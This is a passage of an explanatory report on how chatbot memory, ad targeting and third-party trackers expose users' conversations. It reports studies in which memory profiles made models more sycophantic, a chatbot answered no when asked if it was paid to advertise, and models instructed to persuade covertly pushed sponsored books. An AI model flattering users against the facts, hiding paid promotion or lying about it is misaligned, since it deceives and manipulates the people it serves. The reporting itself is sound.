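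Most entries matched what people had written. On average, 84% of an entry's words appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories, although only 47% appeared in the message that triggered the entry. GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as stating or paraphrasing the user's history, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One person who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana." Some of the poorly rated entries may have been accurate, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

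Dash and colleagues also trained open-weight models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking. When these models wrote a note for every message, the share of notes with sensitive information rose to between 32% and 35%. The team then built a tool that rewrites questions before the user sends them. It would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test of 36 questions, most rewrites revealed less about the user and still produced useful answers. The tool can keep a fact out of memory, but the provider still receives the question through the user's account.

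Men made up 58 of the 80 participants. The study also covers only the entries ChatGPT saved as a list, not the summary OpenAI introduced later.

In Garimella's larger audit, about 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But 23 contained medical records, some with drug names and doses, and two contained working credentials copied word for word. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the memories and calls the work a first pass that needs more checking.

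Notes reveal more about a person when combined. Among 577 people with at least three memories, Garimella rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. A memory file is also much shorter than the conversations it draws on, so it would be convenient for an advertiser or an intelligence service.

### Better answers, or only better recall?

OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general checklist, but with memory it recommends a specific trigger based on the camera, housing and flash models from earlier chats. In OpenAI's own tests, successful recall of facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 (Glasp) to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026 (Aesop Academy, 2026).

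Better recall doesn't necessarily make people happier with the answers. For *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) gave 40 people an AI diary companion for four months and randomly varied how much of their past conversations it received. Accuracy on standard memory tests rose from 19.7% with only a summary to 70.1% with the full history. Satisfaction hardly changed among the 29 people with usable ratings, even though the full history required 22 times as much input text.

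Users referred to past conversations in only about one of every 73 messages. With the full history, the companion correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about subjects that users had brought up again, but it mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its normal replies. Satisfaction was higher when it picked up a reference to an earlier chat, although this result comes from just 48 sessions.

A trial at Google DeepMind also found limited benefits from personalisation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and the third's received neither. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. Personalisation did affect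 how people sought advice and shared information, which matters to a company that stores that information.

Memory is probably most useful when it saves people from repeating themselves. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied 20 people using ChatGPT for software work. Participants liked personalisation when it reduced effort or added relevant details, but some who already knew what they wanted found it unhelpful. Participants also preferred memory limited to one project over memory about them as individuals.

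### More agreement with the user

Giving a chatbot a profile of a user can also make it more likely to agree with them when it should not. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. They measured how often the models supported claims that called for correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

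Adding a different person's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the result. The effect shrank to 2.42 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, so it may be strongest at the start of a chat, when little else is in the prompt.

Meta's experiment used invented users, but a smaller study with real people found a similar pattern. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 American students and used them as context when asking models for personal advice. Memory profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. If the nurse's profile recorded that she was determined to keep running, some models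 might be less likely to tell her to rest.

PersistBench reports much higher failure rates, with a median of 97% across 18 models in tests of whether memory made them agree with the user. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this figure does not describe ordinary use. They also tested whether irrelevant memories affected answers, such as details about a user's education appearing in a reply about health, and found a median failure rate of 53%. The evidence indicates that the risk is real but uneven, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

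### Taking a profile elsewhere

Old transcripts lose much of their value for training, but they may still help a company keep its users. *The Memory Wars* (2025) describes a cycle in which use produces data, the data improves personalisation, and better personalisation encourages more use. A person who leaves has to explain everything again to a new chatbot. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving is psychologically as well as practically difficult when the memory includes intimate disclosures, and that the right to transfer data would make it easier.

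These arguments concern incentives and do not measure how many people stay because of memory. The diary study cannot measure this either, because it required participants to write a minimum amount each month. It does offer some evidence that people find repetition annoying. When participants returned to earlier subjects, they were less satisfied in sessions where they had to write more.

An economic model in *Beyond Provenance* (2026) predicts that a monopolist would not voluntarily let users take their memories elsewhere. The paper leaves open whether competition would change this, since every established company benefits from making it harder for its own users to leave.

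But companies have an obvious reason to help people bring memories in. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced tools for importing memories and chat history into Gemini, starting in the Arab world in March. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains that to move a full history, a user exports it from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads the file. Preparing the export can take up to a day.

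Anthropic's import tool for Claude works by copying and pasting, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. The user gives the old chatbot a prepared request, then pastes its answer into Claude. mguhlin's *Trying Out Claude's Import Tool* quotes part of the request, which is to "List every memory you have stored about me", along with anything else the chatbot has learned from past conversations. The result depends on how completely the old chatbot answers, and any mistaken inferences in the answer are copied too.

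These tools probably make leaving much easier. In the diary study, a summary satisfied people about as well as a full history did, and a summary is easy to copy. People who rely on connected apps or long-running projects may lose more. Importing also creates another copy, so if the nurse moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, Google would have a record of her debts and knee pain, and OpenAI would keep its own records until she deleted them.

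### Viewing, deleting and switching off

ChatGPT users can read and correct a memory summary, ask the chatbot what it remembers, and sometimes see which sources contributed to a reply. None of these gives a complete account, and OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details and that the listed sources may not include everything that shaped a reply. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user complained that the summary offered less precise control than the old list of saved memories and asked for a way to pin exact entries. OpenAI still lets some users switch back to the list.

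Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it. If the nurse deleted her conversation, the entry about her credit cards could remain and appear in a later prompt. To remove it, she would have to delete the chat and the saved memory, check the summary, and remove any files or connected apps that contained the same information. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the source.

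Turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves past chats in the account, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. A separate option, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the information shown in the summary but not the chats. For users who have a chat history setting, turning it off schedules the information derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

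A temporary chat does not create or update memories. It can still use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting, and the user cannot change this setting afterward. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary conversation that can contribute to memory. On personal accounts, OpenAI may train models on remembered information if the user allows training.

OpenAI turns off the newer memory system by default in its healthcare workspaces and warns that its agreement covering patient data does not extend to the feature. A hospital can still turn it on, but staff should then keep patient information out of any chat that uses it.

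The controls don't help people whom a user merely mentions. Garimella found identifying information about other real people in 703 memories belonging to 205 of the 766 users, including children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. If the nurse asked for advice about a colleague, ChatGPT might save the colleague's name, and only the nurse would see an option to delete it.

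## How advertisements are chosen from conversations

OpenAI and Meta both use conversations to sell advertising. OpenAI shows an ad beneath ChatGPT's reply, while the user is still thinking about the subject. Meta infers users' interests from chats with its assistant and uses them to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, perhaps days later. Contextual advertising uses only the current conversation, whereas personalised advertising also uses stored information about the user, such as past chats or a customer list.

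### An ad beneath the reply

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run only on the Free and Go plans and are not shown to accounts that appear to belong to people under 18. To identify those accounts, OpenAI combines the age a user gives with a prediction based on how old the account is, when the person uses it and what they generally talk about. Temporary chats carry no ads. People on the Free plan can also turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

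OpenAI also restricts ads by subject, and does not place them near personal health, mental health or politics. It bans political advertising, but approved health and financial companies may advertise beside other subjects. The nurse's question about her knee should therefore bring no ad. Her loan question falls outside the three restricted subjects, so a lender's ad might appear beneath the answer. Her question about shoes is harder to classify, because it is in the same conversation as the one about her knee and the published rule does not define "near".

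If an ad is allowed, OpenAI's software looks for one that fits. Each advertiser supplies a headline, a description, an image, a web page and "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant. The software compares these with the topic and apparent purpose of the chat. The advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that hints are not exact keywords and do not guarantee a place in any particular conversation. Some advertisers can also list phrases they want to avoid. When several ads fit, an auction decides between them.

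The winning ad appears below the reply, labeled as sponsored. In October OpenAI began testing a second format, which shows several images from one advertiser while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate a picture. OpenAI says ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. The model cannot see the ad by default, but a user who wants to discuss it can add it to the conversation by selecting "Ask ChatGPT". ChatGPT may then refer to that conversation in later chats.

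Finally, OpenAI gives advertisers total views, clicks, spending and conversions, which are purchases or other actions on the advertisers' own sites. It counts conversions using purchase data that advertisers send it. According to The Keyword (2026), under the US privacy policy of 30 April the company also shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, but not conversations. Advertisers can choose whether the system aims for views, clicks or conversions, so what people buy elsewhere can affect which ads appear in later chats.

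### Whether past chats count

Sources disagree about how much of a user's history ChatGPT uses to choose ads. At launch, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads as factors. But on 31 August, Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported that ChatGPT used only the current topic, a rough location and the type of device, and did not yet use its memories.

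Both accounts are correct, but for different places. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) quotes an email sent to European users on 15 August, in which OpenAI promised to start ads without personalisation and to ask people to opt in before changing this. Pogorelec's article gives the same terms without naming a region. OpenAI's help page confirms that personalised ads are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

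An American on the Free plan who has personalisation switched on can see ads chosen using past chats and memories, while a German on the same plan sees ads based on the current conversation and a little context. Notebookcheck reports that ads reached 31 European markets on 24 August with this narrower targeting. According to Digiday, OpenAI's European policy already provides for a later stage in which people who consent will get ads based on past chats, memory, ad history and data from advertisers. The help page's exception does not mention the United Kingdom, where ads started in June.

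Where ad personalisation is available, users can turn it off entirely or exclude only past chats and memory. Neither setting removes ads. Memory can also affect ads indirectly, because OpenAI lists ChatGPT's personalised replies among the signals for personalised ads. If ChatGPT recalls that a user is a nurse who works night shifts while answering a question about shoes, the ad-matching software may use that detail too.

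### How a transcript changes an auction

Suppose the nurse starts a new conversation and asks only about running shoes. Ad A comes from a general sports shop that will pay up to $3 for a click. Ad B comes from a company that sells shoes and training plans to people returning to running, and it will pay up to $5. If advertisers paid their full bids, the chatbot company could estimate its income from each ad as follows:

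revenue per thousand views = 1000 × bid per click × click probability

| Information used | Ad | Bid per click | Click probability | Revenue per thousand views |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current question | A | $3 | 1% | $30 |
| Current question | B | $5 | 0.4% | $20 |
| Question and past chats | A | $3 | 1% | $30 |
| Question and past chats | B | $5 | 1.2% | $60 |

The advertiser behind ad B bids more, but most people who ask about running shoes have no use for what it sells, so ad A wins when the software uses only the question. The nurse's earlier chats show that she has just taken up running again. That triples the chance that she will click on B, so B wins easily. In this example, the company earns more from the same space because its software used her earlier chats as well as her question.

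OpenAI uses what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It considers relevance as well as money, and the winner pays only enough to beat the runner-up. In the simplest version, A would win the first auction at $2 a click, which matches B's $20 per thousand views. B would win the second at $2.50 a click, which matches A's $30. The transcript would then raise the chatbot company's income from $20 to $30 per thousand views, and the advertiser would keep the rest of the benefit by paying half of its maximum bid. If more bidders were interested in people like the nurse, the price would rise and the company would keep more.

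OpenAI has not published its formula, and says the auction also aims to maximise value for users. The example assumes that past chats improve the prediction a great deal, but the current question may already reveal most of what an advertiser needs to know. Someone asking which running shoes to buy, for instance, is an obvious customer for a shoe shop. OpenAI could measure how much personalisation helps by comparing similar campaigns with and without it, but it has not published such a comparison.

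### Lists of people to reach

Advertisers can also tell OpenAI whom they want to reach. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes a test in which the news site 404 Media ran two ads in ChatGPT. Both began "ChatGPT isn't private" and linked to the site's report on contractors who read users' chats. In the context hints, 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy, ChatGPT or current technology. It also found that advertisers can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI checks against its users.

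An advertiser can hash the addresses and phone numbers before uploading them. Hashing turns each one into a code that is hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same code, so two companies can compare lists without exchanging the addresses. OpenAI also accepts raw data. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI hashes the raw data after receiving it, the company repeated that advertisers can upload hashed or raw data.

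OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* says an advertiser can use a customer list to show a campaign only to people on it, hide the campaign from them, or multiply its bid for them by 0.1 to 10. If the sports shop in the auction had the nurse on its list with a multiplier of 3, its maximum bid would rise to $9 and its estimated revenue to $90 per thousand views. Ad A would then beat ad B even if her past chats counted in ad B's favor, so a customer list can affect which ad is chosen more than a transcript does.

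To limit a campaign to an uploaded list or change a bid, an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users. OpenAI does not count entries that match nobody, so its rule is stricter than the one described in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* (Cox and Dellinger, 2026), which treats the threshold as the length of the list. Lists with fewer matches can only be used to exclude people. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* explains that a small inclusion list, unlike a small exclusion list, would aim an ad at a handful of identifiable people. The audience must still contain 25,000 matched users after exclusions, so an advertiser cannot get around the minimum by uploading a large list and excluding nearly everyone on it.

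According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI told 404 Media that being on an advertiser's list does not by itself cause an ad to appear, and that advertisers cannot see who matched or pick out individuals. OpenAI deletes uploaded files after processing them, usually within 24 hours. Digital Applied (2026) adds that OpenAI's terms require advertisers to use their own customer data and prohibit lists bought from data brokers, companies that sell personal data about people who are not their customers.

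Cox acknowledges that these methods are standard in online advertising, but ChatGPT users may not expect them. OpenAI tells users on its help page that ads rely on information that "stays within ChatGPT", which seems inconsistent with using a list that comes from a shop. Zach Edwards, who studies online advertising data, told 404 Media that advertisers sharing such lists should have to register as data brokers and give people a clear way to remove their details.

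It is also unclear whether a user can opt out of being on a list. Dellinger points out that the personalisation setting mentions past chats, activity and preferences, but not identifiers that advertisers upload. OpenAI advises advertisers to avoid customer lists in the European Economic Area and Switzerland while personalised ads are unavailable there, which suggests that the company regards list targeting as personalisation. If so, switching personalisation off should stop list targeting in other countries too, but OpenAI does not promise this in the wording of the setting.

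### Chats that choose ads somewhere else

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and the company's smart glasses, to choose ads and other material for their feeds. It started on 16 December. Meta's software treats the subjects of these conversations, typed or spoken, as evidence of a person's interests and combines them with what the company already knows from the person's clicks, posts and connections.

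*Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) reports an example from Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta. Someone who asks Meta AI for help planning a family holiday might later see more travel videos and hotel ads. Meta said at the time that no ads would appear in the conversation. Showing the ads elsewhere makes their connection to the chat harder to notice than in ChatGPT, where the ad appears directly below the question that prompted it. A Facebook user who sees a hotel ad on Thursday may not think of a chat from Monday.

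Meta excludes sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views from ad targeting, according to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*. The Decoder also reports that the change applies in most regions. At launch Meta left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Elsewhere, people can adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to keep their chats from being used is not to talk to Meta AI. Harris said that many people had assumed Meta was already using chats this way and that the company wanted to give them notice.

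Microsoft has the longest record of putting ads in a chatbot. It started in 2023 with Bing Chat, now called Copilot, according to *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026). By 2024, Copilot and Quora's Poe service were using chat history to personalise ads. Google has experimented with ads in its chatbot. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that his company xAI planned to sell places in Grok's answers, which would put ads closer to the reply than OpenAI's design does.

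### Prices, revenue and forecasts

ChatGPT ads began as an experiment for large companies. According to PPC Land, OpenAI first charged $60 per thousand views and required a commitment of at least $200,000. By mid-April the price had fallen to as little as $25. In May OpenAI opened its buying system to all American businesses, dropped the minimum spend and let advertisers pay by the click. It recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click, though winners in a second-price auction often pay less than they bid. At $3 a click, OpenAI would earn $25 per thousand views if about 0.8% of those views led to a click.

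Annualised advertising revenue, which projects recent sales over twelve months, passed $100 million within six weeks of the launch. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that it had reached $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the $3 billion rate is probably higher than in an ordinary month.

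The Keyword, citing the trade publication Adweek, reports that OpenAI was aiming for about $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. OpenAI has not confirmed either number. The 2026 target now looks out of reach. Ads would have earned only about $1.3 billion that year even if they had brought in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion from launch through August, $2 billion from September through November and $3 billion in December. The 2030 target would require more than thirty times the current rate.

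*ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that several days before the August announcement, ad agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that their ChatGPT campaigns did not perform well. The growing revenue shows that companies want to try the ads, but some of that spending is surely experimental, and repeat spending in 2027 will be better evidence of how well the ads work. Divided among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, $3 billion a year comes to $2.50 each. The average is higher among people who see ads, since many users pay for plans without them or live in countries where ads arrived late or not at all.

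### When the ad is part of the answer

A mention in a chatbot's reply may be worth more to an advertiser than an ad below it. *Straight to the Product* (2026) tracked what shoppers did after an AI assistant named a specific product. Within a day, 2.07% of such answers led to a visit to that product's page, compared with 0.02% in an earlier baseline week. Only 8% of the matched products had come up first in the shopper's own messages, and excluding them hardly changed the result. The study did not test paid recommendations, but it helps explain why a company might want to pay to be named in an answer.

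Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built chatbots that put ads in their replies and recruited 179 Americans, who were told the study was about chatbot personality. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used one that worked unlabelled ads into its replies, and a third saw the same kind of ads with a small "Sponsored" link. Each group was divided between GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4o. Participants completed three set tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, then chose a task of their own and chatted freely for three minutes.

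The system assigned each request to one of 576 topics and picked a product at random from the ten listed for that topic. It also built a profile of the user's likely age, occupation, interests and personality, and instructed the model to tailor its mention of the product to that profile. On average, it advertised products almost eight times per conversation. One participant received a cover letter that praised the design tool Canva as part of the applicant's experience. Another asked whether the chatbot was paid to advertise, and it answered no.

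Between 67% and 88% of participants in the four advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only a handful clicked it. Participants rated the GPT-4o version with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the version without ads, partly because some mistook the product links for references. Once the researchers raised the subject of advertising, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

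The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in Tang and Shin's later summary, that the ads influenced people's choices of products. Twenty-seven people asked the chatbot about an advertised product. Twenty-one said they would follow some of its suggestions in real life, but these included people who saw no ads. Only seven people in the whole study clicked on any link. The researchers did not record purchases, and the ads were far more frequent than a commercial service would probably risk.

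For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger experiment in which they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is the share of books a participant named as promoted that actually were. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

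| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

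Putting sponsored books first made little difference, and the small gap between the chatbot and the search page could have been due to chance. The large effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Labels roughly doubled the detection score but did not reduce this effect by a statistically significant amount. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still more persuasive than both versions that relied on placement alone. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

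Most participants did not feel strongly about their book. Only 30% to 39% kept it when offered a dollar instead, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored, about another 5% of participants in each persuasion group gave theirs up. People may resist persuasion more when they are choosing a loan or a medical product. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser could pay to promote products that already suited the user.

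The experiment offers some support for OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the reply. An ad below an independent answer is more like the placement conditions than the persuasion ones, although a clearly separate box differs from the first item in a list of recommendations. The experiment also shows how much depends on OpenAI keeping to that decision, since changing the instructions given to existing models was enough to nearly triple the share of people who chose sponsored books.

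### Sensitive traits, longer chats and the companies' replies

Even when a sensitive subject is excluded from ad targeting, other conversations can still point to it. Meta excludes health and religion, but a request for a hotel with a step-free shower could count as travel, and a request for restaurants that open after sunset during Ramadan could count as food. Software that learns which ads people click on after making such requests can end up sorting them by disability or faith without using either label. Zaman and Garimella's experiment makes this plausible, although it measured what a model could infer from chats, not what Meta's or OpenAI's advertising software does with them.

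Another gap in OpenAI's rule is that it governs where an ad may appear but does not clearly specify which older messages may be used to choose it. If ChatGPT has saved a note about the nurse's knee, that note could in principle affect the ads she sees weeks later in a chat about shoes. OpenAI's promise not to infer characteristics from sensitive data may not prevent this, because she told ChatGPT about the knee herself.

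OpenAI's main reply on privacy is that advertisers never see chats, memories or personal details. This protection is important, but an advertiser can still infer something about a chat when a user clicks an ad. Suppose a lender writes a context hint about people struggling with credit-card debt and gives that campaign its own web link, which OpenAI's system allows. If the nurse clicks and fills in an application, the lender learns her name and can guess what she was discussing when she saw the ad, though the guess may be wrong because hints are imprecise.

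Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Fortune that Meta's plan adds to the financial incentive to keep people talking, and that a chatbot might start nudging users to reveal details that make them easier to target. Longer conversations let OpenAI show more ads, each earning 2.5 cents at $25 per thousand views, though it must weigh that revenue against the cost of producing more replies. Meta shows no ads in the chat, but it can learn more from each extra message about which ads to show elsewhere.

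OpenAI says that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent and that it puts trust ahead of revenue. In March it reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Meta told Fortune that its AI work was focused on building a good experience for consumers. Neither reply rules out Bender's concern, but there is no direct evidence yet that ads have made either chatbot prolong conversations. Meta was testing how its AI characters affected engagement well before it used chats to choose ads, so advertising would strengthen an existing motive.

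Outsiders can partly test the promise that ads do not influence answers. The site ChatGPT Ad Library sends shopping questions to ChatGPT and records the ads that appear. Bot Mutiny reports that the library has collected at least 43,410 ads across 415,289 placements. Researchers could put the same questions to free and paid accounts and check whether advertisers' products appear more often in the free answers. A persistent difference would suggest that ads influence answers, though it could also arise because free and paid accounts may use different models.

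The remaining argument is that ads cover the high cost of running a chatbot for more than a billion people and keep it free for those who cannot afford a subscription. But this is a better reason to show ads than to personalise them. OpenAI already sells ads in Europe without using past chats, and if that business does well, it will be harder to claim that free access depends on reading those chats. OpenAI also lets people on the Free plan refuse ads in return for tighter limits, whereas Meta's users can keep their conversations out of its advertising only by giving up the assistant.

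## How conversations reach trackers, brokers, courts and thieves

OpenAI's promise that advertisers never see chats applies only to its own advertising system. Conversations can also reach outsiders through third-party code on a chatbot's website, software on the user's computer, court orders and badly protected storage. Users rarely intend this, and the provider may not know it is happening.

### How a tracker reads a chat

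A tracker is third-party code on a website or in an app that reports users' activity to an advertising or analytics company. Site owners install trackers to count visitors, find faults and learn which ads lead to sales. On a shop's website, a tracker typically reports the title and address of each page a customer opens, which reveals little beyond the products they're interested in. But a chatbot's website usually gives each conversation its own page, with a generated title that summarizes the conversation, so the same code reports titles such as "Loan, knee pain and running shoes".

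Suppose the nurse signs up for such a chatbot on her laptop. A tracker copies her email address from the registration form and sends it to the tracker's owner, along with an identification number that it stored in her browser as a cookie. Later she asks about her loan, and the chatbot generates a title for the conversation. When she returns to that conversation the next day, the tracker treats this as a visit to a new page and sends the title with the same number. The tracker's owner can now connect the loan to her email address.

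Many trackers hash the email address first, but any company that already has the nurse's address can still recognise her.

Some trackers collect more than the title. Session-replay tools record what appears on a page so that developers can watch how people use it. On a chatbot's page, the recording includes the conversation. A few sites put the user's question into the page address, which almost every tracker collects.

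### What leaves the browser

Bekos and colleagues at Stony Brook University tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, connecting from the eastern United States. Of these, 25 were general chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law. The team opened free accounts and accepted all cookies. On the general sites, they asked about the weather in a city, asked for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods, and switched between the two conversations. They then searched everything the browser had sent for their exact questions and the titles the chatbots had given the conversations.

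Twenty-one sites sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. The true numbers may be 20 and 8, because the study seems to count iAsk and its companion mode as one site in the total but as two in the results. Titles vary in how much they reveal. On Character.AI and PolyBuzz, where people talk to invented characters, the title was only the character's name.

The specialised sites were no safer than the general ones. Five of the 17 sent prompts to trackers, compared with four of the 25 general sites. One health chatbot sent a tracker a prompt describing anxiety and trouble sleeping. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request. Of the 13 general sites that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and eight of those sent the address and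 the title or prompt to the same company.

To find out which actions caused the leaks, the team examined nine general sites with a browser that logs every operation a script performs. Six leaked as soon as the user sent a prompt, and all nine leaked the title when the user returned to an earlier conversation. On two sites, Microsoft's session-replay tool, Clarity, captured the question from the text box before the chatbot had generated a title. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

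Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Three, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent Clarity the question and readable parts of the reply. Claude and Mistral sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, which runs their customer-support window, even if the user never opened it. This is less worrying than sending those details to an advertising network, because a support company normally works for the chatbot provider. The team saw no conversation content or user identity reach any third party from private or temporary chats.

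The chatbot companies can fix most of this by using neutral page titles or changing the trackers' settings. ChatGPT and Grok removed those trackers during the Stony Brook study, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers contacted it. Privacy policies often mention page views and clicks without explaining that on a chatbot's website these include the subject of a conversation.

### Shared links and rejected cookies

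In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine leading chatbots in Spain in May 2026. Most of the team works at IMDEA Networks, a Madrid research institute. They asked health questions on the websites and Android apps, varying the cookie choice, the type of account and whether they shared the conversation. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps they could test sent a conversation's web address, title, text or screenshot to outside services.

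The most common leak was the chat's address, and how much that matters depends on who can open the page. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that anyone with the link could read all of a Grok conversation unless the user had changed the default setting. Perplexity conversations were also public if the user had no account. A ChatGPT or Claude link normally opens only for its owner. ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, a critique of the team's first findings, argues that only the leaks from Grok and some Perplexity settings could have exposed conversations, and that describing the other leaks the same way is misleading.

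Sharing a conversation removes that protection on all nine services, because anyone with the link can open it without logging in. Grok also created a screenshot for each shared page. Meta and TikTok received the screenshot and the user's latest prompt, and Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* also lists Google as a recipient.

The researchers have no evidence that the recipients read the conversations. But after the researchers put unique web links into Grok chats, visitors from 70 network addresses in 14 countries opened the links over the following hours and days. These visits show that people or automated programs had obtained the links, but not who the visitors were or whether the links came from a tracker.

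Trackers kept collecting data on four of the nine services after users rejected cookies, and Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. If Claude users accepted all cookies, Anthropic's own servers forwarded data about their activity to eleven advertising platforms, and an ad blocker in the browser could not stop this. The forwarding did not occur if users rejected cookies. Paying for an account made no clear difference on any service.

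The team sent its early findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the United Kingdom on 13 April 2026. In May the Spanish authority cited the work and asked for the subject to be discussed at a June meeting of the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate. Cornelißen found no account of the outcome in the study. The researchers also contacted xAI about Grok, but by September the company had not replied and the links were still public.

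### Why the two counts differ

Half of the Stony Brook sites leaked titles, while two thirds of the IMDEA sites leaked something from a conversation. The IMDEA figure is higher mainly because it counts addresses and identification numbers as well as titles and prompts. Three of the nine IMDEA sites leaked titles.

Bekos and colleagues tested the same nine services among their 42 and also found three that leaked titles, but only Grok appears on both lists. The Stony Brook study also lists ChatGPT and DeepSeek, while the IMDEA study lists Gemini and Mistral. Gemini's titles went to Google Analytics, which IMDEA counted as a leak to a third-party service. Stony Brook did not, because Google owns both products.

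The remaining differences probably come from location and timing. Websites often load different trackers in Spain and the United States, and companies add and remove them from week to week, so neither study shows which chatbots are safe today. The Stony Brook total also counts a small legal assistant the same as ChatGPT, so "half of chatbot sites" does not mean half of all conversations.

### Browser extensions that copy whole conversations

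A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to the browser, and many extensions have permission to read every page the user opens. Such an extension on the nurse's laptop could copy both her questions and the replies. Encryption would not help, because the extension reads the text after the browser has decrypted it, and the chatbot provider would probably not notice the copying.

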